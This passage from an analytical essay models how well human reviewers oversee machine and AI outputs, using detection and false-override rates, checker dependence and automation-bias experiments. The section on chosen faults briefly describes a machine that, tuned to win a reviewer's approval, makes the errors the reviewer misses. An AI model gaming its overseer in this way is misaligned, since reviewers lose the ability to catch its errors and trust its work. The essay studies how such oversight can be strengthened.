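For example, if Pc is 0.1 and Pt is 0.2, the operator fails 28% of the time. Under a weakest-link rule, the operator would fail 20% of the time.

The method also includes a rule for combining the conditions that affect a single stage, which is closer to Hondrich and Ruschemeier's claim. It lists 20 such conditions in four groups (environment and situation, system, personnel, and task), which largely overlap with their system, user and context factors. Three conditions set a base error rate for the stage: how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Each of the other 17 can raise this rate by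 a percentage, and the method adds these percentages together, so two problems that each add 50% would double the base rate. An older NRC method multiplies such effects instead, as Chang and colleagues point out, so the same two problems would raise the base rate by a factor of 2.25.

Neither method takes a minimum. In both, removing one bad condition can offset adding another. This is modest evidence against the weakest-link rule. The NRC drew its error rates from more than 300 sources, but it built the method to assess human actions at nuclear plants, not people reviewing a machine's advice. Simple addition is also only the default. The formula has a separate term for interactions, which analysts leave at one unless data suggest otherwise.

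### The pair as a whole

If the person checking a machine's output never spoiled a correct one, the two would form a parallel system, in which a result is wrong only when the machine makes an error and the person fails to catch it. With a machine error rate of 10% and a detection rate of 0.48, 0.1 × 0.52 = 5.2% of results would be wrong. Any check that caught some errors would improve reliability.

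But people also make false overrides, in which they change a correct machine output to a wrong one. A correct output has to get past the person, so for these outputs the machine and the person are in series. If e is the machine's error rate, d the detection rate and f the share of correct outputs that the person spoils, then the share of wrong results is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the machine's errors that the person fails to correct, and the second the errors that the person introduces. Suppose that f is 2%. With a machine that is wrong 10% of the time, the pair is wrong in

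0.1 × 0.52 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.052 + 0.018 = 7.0%

of cases, which is better than the machine alone. With a machine that is wrong 1% of the time, the same person leaves

0.01 × 0.52 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0052 + 0.0198 = 2.5%

of results wrong, two and a half times as many as the machine alone. The person is no worse at checking than before. There are simply fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil.

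The check breaks even when the pair is wrong exactly as often as the machine:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f = e

(1 − e)f = ed

e = f/(d + f)

Here the break-even error rate is 0.02/(0.48 + 0.02), or 4%. At that rate, the machine produces 24 correct outputs for every wrong one. In every 25 outputs, the person corrects an average of 0.48 errors and spoils an average of 24 × 0.02 = 0.48 correct outputs, so the check leaves the error rate unchanged.

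| Machine's error rate | Machine errors left | Errors the person adds | Pair's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 1.6% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| 4% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

As the machine's error rate approaches zero, the pair's error rate approaches f, the false override rate. If d and f stay the same as the machine improves (which they may not), even a perfect machine would leave this pair with a 2% error rate. The pair's error rate can fall below that only if the person overrides fewer correct outputs.

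This limit is easy to overlook because discussions of oversight tend to focus on the errors people miss. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, is one exception because it also considers the risks that human intervention introduces.

The break-even rate treats all errors as equally bad, which is often unreasonable. A pharmacist who lets through a lethal prescription does more harm than one who withholds a safe medicine for an afternoon. If a missed error is k times as harmful as a false override, the break-even rate falls to f/(kd + f). With k = 10, it drops from 4% to about 0.4%, so checking the machine with a 1% error rate becomes worthwhile. The pair still makes more errors than the machine alone, but those errors do less total harm.

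An organisation can also avoid the problem by having a person check only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose the machine with a 1% error rate flags a tenth of its outputs as doubtful, and this tenth contains 60% of its errors. Of 1,000 outputs, the person then reviews 100, of which six are wrong. This 6% error rate is above the break-even point, although the machine's overall rate is below it. The person corrects about 2.9 errors and introduces about 1.9, which leaves nine wrong results. There would be ten with no review and 25 if the person reviewed every output.

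The amount of human review a machine needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, possibly because the second was better at identifying its own errors. This difference matters because human review is widely used. In a survey by Pan and colleagues that the same paper cites, 74% of 86 deployed systems relied mainly on human evaluation.

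### False overrides in clinical studies

The 2% false override rate is an invented figure, and real rates can be much higher. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI system, and then made a final decision. The paper records whether the doctor's first diagnosis, the machine's output and the final decision were right in each case. These counts are enough to calculate d, f and the break-even rate for each study.

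| Study | Detection rate | False override rate | Machine's error rate | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 66.3% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 23.2% |
| Heart ECG | 28.6% | 17.3% | 30.0% | 37.8% |
| Spinal X-ray | 85.9% | 11.2% | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 48.6% | 16.3% | 16.5% | 25.2% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 39.4% | 9.9% | 19.2% | 20.1% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 62.8% | 10.4% | 20.0% | 14.2% |
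| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 41.8% | 5.5% | 27.1% | 11.6% |

In the spinal X-ray, ulcerative colitis and colorectal studies, the machine's error rate was above the break-even rate, so the doctors' final decisions were more accurate than the machine's. In the other four studies, the doctors' decisions were less accurate. A high detection rate did not guarantee an improvement. The doctors in the knee study corrected two thirds of the machine's errors, compared with 42% in the colorectal study, but they also changed a fifth of its correct outputs to incorrect ones.

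Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of the break-even condition: for the pair to beat the machine, the person must correct more of its outputs than they spoil. The proof doesn't assume anything about how people reach their decisions, or that human and machine errors are independent. Because d is measured on the cases where the machine was wrong, and f on the cases where it was right, both already reflect any dependence between the errors. Estimates of d and f from tests on other cases are not guaranteed to reflect it.

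Most false overrides in these studies came from doctors who kept a wrong diagnosis they had made before seeing the machine's output. This happened in 1,944 (87%) of the 2,222 cases where doctors wrongly overrode a correct output. The false override rates in the table may therefore be too high for ordinary review, where the reviewer sees the machine's output first and has no earlier answer to defend. The detection rates may also be too high, because a doctor who is already right only has to keep their answer to correct the machine.

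### A machine as the second chance

The arrangement can also run the other way, with the machine checking the person. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues from the parallel formula that even a mediocre machine is valuable in this role. The paper is a response to LabSafety Bench, a test by Zhou and colleagues of how well AI models deal with hazards in scientific laboratories. Zhou and colleagues concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy, because none got above 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour objects that this treats the machine as if it worked alone. If a researcher finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 70%, the share that both miss is

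0.2 × 0.3 = 6%

A researcher working alone would miss 20% of hazards. Adding an AI that finds only 60% of hazards would still reduce the share missed to 8%. The gain is largest for a tired researcher on a night shift who finds only half the hazards, because an AI that finds 70% reduces the share missed from 50% to 15%.

Radpour is right that a machine's score alone does not determine how safe a laboratory is. A fixed pass mark of 70% would rule out a tool that catches most of what a competent researcher overlooks. The 6% figure is much less certain because it depends on three conditions that a real laboratory may not meet.

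The multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent. If the AI misses every hazard that the researcher misses, it adds nothing and 20% of hazards still get through. None get through if their misses never coincide. Radpour expects the correlation to be weak, since an AI does not get tired or develop tunnel vision in an emergency. But there are other reasons for missing a hazard. For example, a hazard that few people have written about may be unfamiliar to both the researcher and a model trained on what people have written.

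The researcher also has to keep finding 80% of the hazards after the AI is introduced. The students in the prescribing experiment missed more errors with faulty alerts than with no alerts, so a second layer can weaken the first. The NRC's method gives surprisingly little credit for a second checker. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the lack of a backup or peer check raises an operator's error rate by 10%. Removing an independent checker who caught 70% of errors would more than triple it. The comparison is rough, because the method can also credit specific opportunities to recover from an error, but losing a checker who caught only about one error in eleven would produce a 10% increase.

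The researcher also has to act on every correct flag. Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on this, but the calculations leave it out. In the experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants adopted 77.0% of the model's correct suggestions. If researchers acted on the same share of correct hazard warnings, the AI would in effect find 0.7 × 0.77 = 54% of hazards. The share missed would then be 9.2% instead of 6%, and 23% instead of 15% on the night shift. The night-shift figure is probably still too low, because it assumes that a researcher tired enough to miss half the hazards responds to warnings as well as anyone else.

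The calculation also gives false alarms no weight. Radpour defends this by calling a false positive "an operational friction" and a false negative "a systemic catastrophe". Whether that is reasonable depends on the number of false alarms, which cannot be worked out from the 70% detection rate alone. Suppose a laboratory carries out 1,000 procedures, 20 of them hazardous, and the AI wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The AI then raises 14 correct flags and 98 false ones. The researcher would have found 16 of the hazards alone. If the misses are independent, the AI finds an average of 2.8 of the remaining four, or one additional hazard for every 35 false alarms.

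Thirty-five two-minute stops are worth making if the hazard is an explosion, but not if it is an unlabelled bottle of saline. False alarms can also cause errors as well as waste time, as when false alerts led students to withhold safe medicines. The conditions also conflict. A researcher who acts on every flag acts on all 98 false ones, but one who has learned that seven flags in eight are false will probably start to ignore them, including some of the 14 correct ones.

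## Errors that the human and the machine share

When the person's misses and the machine's are not independent, the parallel formula fails, but their separate miss rates still confine the share of problems that both miss to a range. Let a be the share of problems that the person misses, b the share that the machine misses, and J the share that both miss. Then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(a, b)

The upper limit holds because the problems that both miss are a subset of the problems each one misses. The lower limit holds because the share of problems that at least one of them misses, a + b − J, cannot exceed 1. In Radpour's laboratory, where the researcher misses 20% of problems and the AI misses 30%, the lower limit is zero. But if a tired person misses 70% and a weak machine misses 60%, at least 30% of problems must get past both.

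If the human's and the machine's misses overlap completely, the share of problems that both miss, J, equals the smaller of their two miss rates, so the pair is still as good as its better member. This assumes that each still detects everything it would detect alone, and that someone fixes every problem either of them finds.

### Why misses coincide

Two checkers who never see each other's work can still miss the same problems, because some problems are hard for both of them. Suppose that half of the laboratory's hazards are obvious and half are obscure. The AI misses 10% of the obvious ones and 50% of the obscure ones, which averages 30%. The researcher misses 5% and 35%, which averages 20%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, they will both miss the same 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the obvious hazards and 0.5 × 0.35 = 17.5% of the obscure ones. The average is 9%, which is 50%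 more than the 6% given by the parallel formula.

In general, the rate at which the human and the machine both err equals the product of their average error rates plus the covariance of those rates, which measures how far they rise and fall together from case to case. In the laboratory, the covariance is 0.03. The rule comes from Eckhardt and Lee, who modelled programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Knight and Leveson tested 27 such programs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the rule to AI systems that write software and the reviewers who look for flaws in it.

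Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap in errors by dividing the observed joint error rate by the product of the separate error rates. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and the laboratory's ratio is 1.5. Ghanem expects a person and a machine to overlap less than two machines trained on similar data, but treats this as something to measure for each pair. The evidence about people is indirect. For example, doctored inputs that reliably fool machine classifiers affect human observers much less, and only under severe time limits.

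### Five levels of dependence

Analysts of nuclear plants often lack the data to estimate a covariance, but they can use ready-made formulas. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) sets out the method now known as THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). It grades the dependence between two tasks, such as one person's work and another person's check of it, from zero to complete. Each level has a formula that converts b, the second person's miss rate in isolation, into that person's miss rate on errors the first person has already missed.

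| Dependence | Second person's miss rate after a first miss | With b = 10% | Both miss, if the first person also misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | b | 10% | 1.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19b)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6b)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + b)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

If a second checker would miss 10% of errors when working alone (b = 0.1), the formula for high dependence gives a failure probability of (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. The second checker then catches only 45% of the errors that the first one let through, instead of 90%. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five formulas are weighted averages of b, which represents independence, and 1, which represents certain failure. The weight on certain failure is 0%, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%, depending on the formula.

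The analyst has to judge which level of dependence applies. Swain and Guttmann advise a higher level when two tasks are close together in time or space, or when the two people have similar training and status. In their example, someone prepares a tax return and then checks it. If the person immediately adds up a column of figures again in the same direction, the second attempt is highly dependent on the first. Adding upwards instead reduces the dependence, although a 3 that looks like an 8 may still mislead the person both times. A day later the arithmetic is practically independent, but an ambiguous instruction on the form will probably mislead the same reader again.

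Little evidence supports the weights. Swain and Guttmann called them interim values and chose them because they gave believable answers. They had rejected an earlier version, in which low dependence had a weight of about a quarter, because the jump from zero dependence was too large. According to Yang and Park, analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park have begun to estimate the weights from students operating a simulated reactor. They list eight pairs of actions, with weights from 20% to 100%. But each estimate rests on one or two joint failures in at most 16 trials, and the list contains no pair without a joint failure, which would have had a weight of zero. The same student also performed both actions, so the data don't measure dependence when one party checks another.

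The handbook's formula can give a higher joint failure rate than overlap alone could produce. In one of the handbook's examples, two highly dependent tasks have error rates of 1% and 0.1% in isolation. If the task with the 1% error rate comes first, the formula gives a joint failure rate of about 0.5%. Overlap alone could produce at most 0.1%, because the second task fails only that often in isolation. For both to fail in 0.5% of cases, the second task must fail at least five times as often as it would in isolation. The formula therefore allows for the first task making performance on the second one worse. This is deliberate, since the handbook's examples of dependence include a first failure that causes extreme anxiety. The NRC's newer model goes further by addressing how a first failure changes the context in which people perform later actions.

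### Overlap and interference

Overlap means that the person and the machine miss the same problems, although each detects as much as it would alone. Interference means that the person detects less because the machine is there. At worst, overlap removes the benefit of a second checker, whereas interference can make the pair perform worse than the person alone. For example, if an AI's presence raises a researcher's miss rate from 20% to 40%, as many as 30% of hazards can get past both.

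In data from a working organisation, it is easy to confuse errors caused by hard problems with errors caused by reliance on the machine. Suppose that people miss 60% of the problems that their machine also misses. These may be hard problems, of which the same people would have missed 60% without the machine, or ordinary problems that people stopped looking for because they had the machine. Telling these explanations apart requires people who face the same kinds of problem without the machine, and machine failures that are unrelated to how hard the problems are.

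The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues met both requirements. Each student worked through nine scenarios, one for each combination of the three alert conditions and three levels of task complexity. The researchers randomised which scenarios came with which alert condition. A simple scenario contained six pieces of information, including three medicines to prescribe, and a complex one contained 17, including eight medicines. The third level was a simple scenario with an interruption. While the student was reading about a drug, the system required them to calculate a dose, for which they had to find and remember three facts.

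| Share of scenarios in which students missed the planted error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Simple, with interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| All | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |

The faulty alerts were assigned to scenarios at random, so the planted errors in those scenarios were no harder, on average, than those in the scenarios without alerts. The excess of almost 29 points in missed errors is therefore due to interference, not overlap.

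The exact cause of the interference is less clear, because the faulty software also flagged a safe medicine. A student who withheld that medicine may have felt the problem was solved and stopped looking. No condition had an alert system that simply stayed silent, so the effect of silence alone could be smaller than 29 points.

Correct alerts prevented many errors. The 8.3% of errors that remained came from students who overrode a correct alert, sometimes reasoning that the patient usually took the medicine. Correct alerts did not significantly change how often students withheld a safe medicine, which happened in 5.3% of these scenarios. Students made 320 prescribing mistakes of all kinds without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with faulty ones, including slips unrelated to the planted errors.

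Neither complexity nor interruptions affected automation bias. The weakest-link rule predicts this if the students' knowledge was the limiting factor, because changing the task or the working conditions should then make no difference as long as neither becomes worse than their knowledge. But a model that adds or multiplies the factors would also predict no visible effect if the factors barely changed, which may have been the case here. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that the manipulation of complexity may have been too weak to test its effect. Without alerts, students missed 45.8% of errors in simple scenarios and 48.3% in complex ones, so the extra information hardly made the errors harder to find, although it did make students more likely to withhold a safe medicine (12.5% of complex scenarios against 3.3% of simple ones). The interruptions may also have been too mild, because the half-finished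 order stayed on the screen and reminded students where they had been.

### When unreliable alerts are worth having

The miss rates allow a rough calculation of how often alerts can fail before they do more harm than good. If the alerts fail in a share q of cases and are correct in the rest, students who use them miss

0.083(1 − q) + 0.778q = 0.083 + 0.695q

of the dangerous medicines. Unaided students miss 0.491, so the alerts help as long as q is below 0.408/0.695, or about 0.59. A hospital could also enforce the alerts automatically, so that the software blocks every medicine it flags and nobody looks for further errors. Enforcement would miss exactly the share q. Students with alerts do better than enforcement when 0.083 + 0.695q is less than q, which is when q is above about 0.27. Below that point, the correct alerts that students override outnumber the errors that they find for themselves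 when the alerts fail.

The limit of 0.59 exists only because of interference. If students had been as careful with faulty alerts as they were without alerts, they would have missed 49.1% of the errors in both cases. Their overall miss rate would then have been 0.083 + 0.408q, which never exceeds the unaided rate of 0.491.

These thresholds are illustrations, because q is an assumed value that nobody measured in a hospital. Half of the experiment's scenarios with alerts had faulty ones, so the students' behaviour is known only for q = 0.5, where the formula gives a miss rate of 43%, slightly better than the unaided 49.1%. At other values of q, the students would probably behave differently, which would change the two rates in the formula. People who had seen the alerts fail once in a hundred cases would presumably trust them more, and those who had seen them fail nine times in ten would ignore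 them.

The calculation also leaves out false alerts, and including them changes the conclusion about the experiment. Suppose that withholding a safe medicine is as bad as prescribing a dangerous one, and that every alert failure includes a false alert, as it did in the study. Unaided students then make 0.491 + 0.074 = 0.565 errors per scenario. Students with alerts make 0.136 + 1.285q, which is 0.78 at q = 0.5, so the alerts are worth having only if q is below about 0.33. Equal weights probably undervalue the alerts, since most of the planted errors were serious, but giving any positive weight to withholding safe medicines lowers the limit on q from 0.59.

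### How exposure to the machine affects independence

Ghanem argues that a reviewer's independence from a machine "erodes with exposure", and treats it as a property of the pair that depends on how an organisation arranges the review. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view tends to adopt its assumptions, and so is more likely to miss what the machine missed. A person who has long watched a reliable machine also stops checking closely. Ghanem cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe that it was secure. Ghanem proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, that known faults be planted among the cases, and that reviewers practise without the machine to keep their skills.

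The argument is plausible, but it combines two processes that may work at different speeds and need different remedies. Seeing a single answer from the machine can influence a reviewer immediately, and hiding that answer for a minute prevents this. Growing used to a reliable machine may take months, and having the reviewer record a judgement first helps little if that judgement is careless. Ghanem reports no measurements of the same reviewers over time, so it remains unclear how quickly they lose their independence and whether the loss levels off.

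Ghanem's ratio would also not reflect some of the damage. It is equivalent to the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own flaws divided by their miss rate on independently planted flaws. If a reviewer goes from missing 20% of both kinds to missing 60% of both, the ratio stays at 1. The reviewer is still statistically independent of the machine but catches half as many flaws as before. To detect interference, an organisation therefore also needs to know how well its reviewers do without the machine.

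### Faults that someone chooses

The weakest-link rule is literally correct when someone selects faults to get past the check. Suppose a reviewer detects 95% of one type of fault, 90% of a second and 40% of a third. If the three types occur at random and equally often, the reviewer detects 75% of faults on average. A fraudster who knows these rates will submit only the third type, which lowers the detection rate to 40%. The same happens without intent if a process keeps whatever passes. For example, a machine repeatedly adjusted to win the reviewer's approval will tend to make the kind of error the reviewer overlooks.

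The overall detection rate is an average of the rates for each type of fault, weighted by how often each type occurs. Selecting the faults that are least likely to be detected puts all the weight on the lowest rate. Raising detection of the first type from 95% to 100% then does not change the overall rate, while raising detection of the third from 40% to 60% increases it by 20 points. A reviewer who detected 75% of every type would do no better against random faults but would detect almost twice as many of the selected ones.

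This doesn't support the claim about the system, the user and the context, because the minimum is over types of fault. Within each type, the three factors may still add or multiply to produce the 95%, the 90% and the 40%. A fraudster may also be able to choose which reviewer receives a false claim, or when to submit it, such as at the end of a long shift. The minimum is then over combinations of fault type, time and reviewer, but each combination still has its own detection rate, and the fraudster can't control how the three factors determine that rate.

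Even the minimum over types assumes that all faults are worth the same to whoever chooses them. If a fault of the second type brings in ten times as much money as one of the third, a fraudster can expect more from the second type, even though it gets through only 10% of the time and the third gets through 60% of the time, because 0.10 × 10 is greater than 0.60 × 1. Losses would then be higher than if the fraudster had chosen the third type, which is the easiest to get through, despite a detection rate of 90%.

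Economists have a parallel set of rules for how separate contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that the amount of a public good, which benefits everybody, need not be the sum of individual contributions. It can also be the smallest contribution (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to the reliability of computer systems and illustrated them with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on its builders' total effort or on its lowest point, and if there are several walls, only the highest may matter. The lowest point decides the outcome if attackers can find it. If they attacked without knowing where it was, the wall's average height would be a better guide.

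Varian mainly studies how the rule affects people's effort. Each person weighs the benefit of a working system against the cost of their own effort. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by doing more than the least diligent person, so the person with the least to gain relative to their costs sets the reliability. Adding people whose costs vary then makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very costly. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the person with the most to gain does all the work and the others free ride. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested predictions of this kind and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

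A machine does not weigh effort against benefit, but Varian's model can still help explain why it might reduce a person's effort. In the total-effort version, someone who sees what others have contributed only makes up the difference to their own target. Suppose a reviewer thinks a file deserves the equivalent of ten minutes of checking and believes the software has supplied six. The reviewer then spends four minutes, and the file is no safer than before the office bought the software. If the software's contribution was worth only two minutes, the file is less safe. On this account, interference could result from a reasonable decision to save effort, based on a wrong estimate of what the software contributed, and it is most likely when either checker can catch the error. The students in the prescribing experiment had clear instructions to double check, which makes their reduced effort harder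 to defend, but their mistakes in a simulation harmed nobody. Doctors with real patients have more to lose and may free ride less.

Varian also considers an attacker whose effort counts against the defender's. If the defender has the better ratio of costs to benefits, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter an attack. An attacker may therefore leave a gap in a check alone if exploiting it takes more effort than it is worth, and the relevant figure is then again the average over random faults.

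Selection makes overlap much more harmful. Suppose the reviewer who detects 95%, 90% and 40% of the three fault types can use one of two machines. Both machines detect 57% of random faults, but one is weak on the third type, as the reviewer is, and the other is strong on it. The table assumes that there is no interference and that misses are independent within each type.

| Share of faults detected | Reviewer alone | With a machine that detects 90%, 50% and 30% | With a machine that detects 30%, 50% and 90% |
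|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 95% | 99.5% | 96.5% |
| Second type | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Third type | 40% | 58% | 94% |
| Random faults | 75% | 84% | 95% |
| Chosen faults | 40% | 58% | 94% |

The two machines would get the same score if each were tested alone. But detection is higher with the machine that is strong where the reviewer is weak, by 11 points when faults are random and by 36 points when they are chosen.

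## Experiments that change one factor at a time

These calculations take the reviewer's detection rates as given. Real rates depend on the system, the person and the working conditions, and researchers have studied these factors in two ways. In some studies they manipulate a factor, for example by showing a warning to a randomly chosen half of the participants. The two halves then differ on average only in the warning, so any systematic difference in their errors is due to it. In other studies they only measure a factor, such as years of experience, and compare people with more of it to people with less. Those people also differ in age, training and the work they do, any of which might explain the result.

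### The number of steps in a check

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the evidence on the number of steps a check requires, the factor that Hondrich and Ruschemeier later assigned to the system. Most research on automation bias had come from human factors, a field that studies how people work with equipment such as cockpits and control panels. The prevailing view in that field was that the bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once.

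Lyell and Coiera searched for studies from 1983 to 2015 in which people made errors while working with automation. Of the 890 papers they found, 40 met their criteria, and only six of those concerned health care. They rated the verification complexity of each task and noted whether people were doing something else at the same time. Automation bias also occurred when people had only one task. In those cases, people were typically diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a process, and checking the machine took many steps.

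This is a measured association, because the ratings compare tasks from different experiments. Diagnosing a fault takes more steps than watching a gauge, but it also usually takes more knowledge, and a wrong diagnosis can look as plausible as a right one. Few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. Lyell and Coiera also included only tasks that participants could do by hand and whose automation they could verify, so the review doesn't cover checks that a person can't do.

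More recent experiments suggest that a short check offers little protection by itself. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to imagine they were clinicians and classify tissue samples for an invented disease by whether each sample had more dark or light cells. The sample appeared on the screen with the AI's verdict, so checking the verdict meant looking at one picture. The simulated AI was always wrong about one type of sample, which in the third experiment was the type with 60% dark cells. People working without the AI misclassified 4% of these samples, while people who saw its wrong verdicts misclassified about a third of them.

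Lyell and Coiera could still be right that more steps produce more bias, since a longer check might have led to even more errors. But an organisation can't assume that people will look at the evidence just because looking is easy. The same caution applies to explanations, which are meant to shorten a check as the drawn path does for the maze. Vicente and Matute describe research on explanations as mixed, and cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

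### Doctors with wrong advice from a language model

Experiments can also vary how often the system's advice is right. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial that does this with doctors, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors came from several medical institutions in Pakistan. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model, alongside conventional sources. Half received the model's recommendations unchanged, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

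Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which doctors had received flawed recommendations. They considered the range of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

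Those averages mix three flawed cases with three sound ones. If the errors had no effect on the sound cases, the doctors must have scored about 62% on the flawed ones, because the average of 62 and 85 is roughly 73. The same arithmetic gives 62% for first-choice diagnoses. On this assumption, wrong recommendations lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 23 points, and the doctors still got most of those cases right. But only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, so some never saw the errors, and the effect on those who read them was probably larger than 23 points.

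Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, but the trial had no group that worked without the model. Correct recommendations may well have raised the scores of the doctors who received them, so part of the gap could be help that the other doctors did not get rather than harm from the errors. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats trials without the necessary comparison group as a "signal" that needs further testing, which seems the right way to read this one.

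*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. It reports that wrong AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline, while correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. This study and the prescribing experiment make it likely that at least some of the gap among the doctors in Pakistan was harm.

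The trial has two other limits. Every doctor had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating a model's output critically, so the trial shows that trained doctors are still susceptible, but not whether the course made them less so. With only six cases, the doctors also had little chance to learn how reliable the recommendations were. The result therefore describes how doctors respond when errors appear, and we can't infer from it how people adjust to an aid they know is wrong half the time.

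### Judging before seeing the advice

A system's designer can also choose when people see its advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, randomly assigned to three groups of 80. They worked through 12 classroom scenarios, each with four possible teaching plans and four rationales. An answer counted as correct only if both the plan and the rationale matched an expert panel's choice, so guessing would succeed one time in 16.

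One scenario described a pupil who rarely volunteered in class but took notes and completed tasks. The experts held that silence alone did not show a lack of engagement. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that the pupil's silence showed a lack of engagement. Yan had GPT-4 draft both kinds of recommendation, then revised them so that the misleading ones contained one central mistake but sounded as professional as the others.

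In the judgment-first group, participants recorded an answer, then saw the AI's recommendation and gave a final answer. In the advice-first group, participants saw the recommendation with the scenario, answered, reread the scenario and could then revise their answer. The third group had no AI. Each participant with AI received six correct and six misleading recommendations, without being told which were which.

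| Share of final answers that were correct | Judgment first | Advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Correct recommendation | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first raised the detection rate by 16 points. Participants who saw the advice first reproduced both the plan and the rationale of a misleading recommendation in 46.8% of cases, compared with 25.8% for those who judged first. When the advice was misleading, the judgment-first group did about as well as the group without AI, while the advice-first group did worse. These figures exclude participants who failed an attention check or rushed, but the effect was nearly as large when Yan included them.

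With correct recommendations, the order made no significant difference, though Yan acknowledges that the study could not establish that the two orders are equivalent. People who have committed to an answer may refuse to give it up when the machine is right, and the confidence interval for the effect of judging first runs from a loss of roughly 12 points to a gain of about 3. If the true loss is the observed 1 point, judging first is better overall when the AI is wrong in more than about 6% of cases. If the loss is 12 points, that threshold rises to about 43%.

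Yan also points out that the groups differed in more than order. Those who judged first had to form their own answer and commit to it, so the benefit may come from that effort rather than from the delay. Still, Ghanem's proposal that reviewers record their own judgement first now has direct experimental support, at least within a single session and with advice that is wrong half the time.

On a scale from 0 to 100, Yan's participants in both groups reported an average confidence of 77 in their correct answers and about 64 in their incorrect ones. Asking people to check only when they feel unsure would save effort, but if they rechecked only answers with a confidence below 50, they would presumably miss many of the errors.

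### Practice with failures, and warnings

One user factor that researchers can manipulate is what people know about a machine's failures. In a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some only heard that the aid could be wrong, while others saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those who had seen it fail later looked up more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses, though they still did not check everything. A sample of 24 is too small to conclude much about how often people go on to follow a wrong diagnosis.

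Later work has mostly tested warnings, which cost less than training. Vicente and Matute's three experiments all used the tissue samples, and in each the simulated AI was wrong in 10 of 60 assisted cases. They kept its errors out of the first ten cases because earlier studies had found that people who see an AI fail at the start are less likely to follow it. That finding fits Bahner and colleagues' result, but delaying the errors means that the experiments measure the effect of a warning before people have seen the AI fail.

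In the first experiment, with 175 university students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read the equivalent statement that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. On the samples where the AI was wrong, the groups made errors in 13%, 20% and 29% of cases respectively. The only significant difference was between the first and third groups, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted cases. Because the first two groups did not differ significantly, Vicente and Matute's conclusion that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy is broader than their data support.

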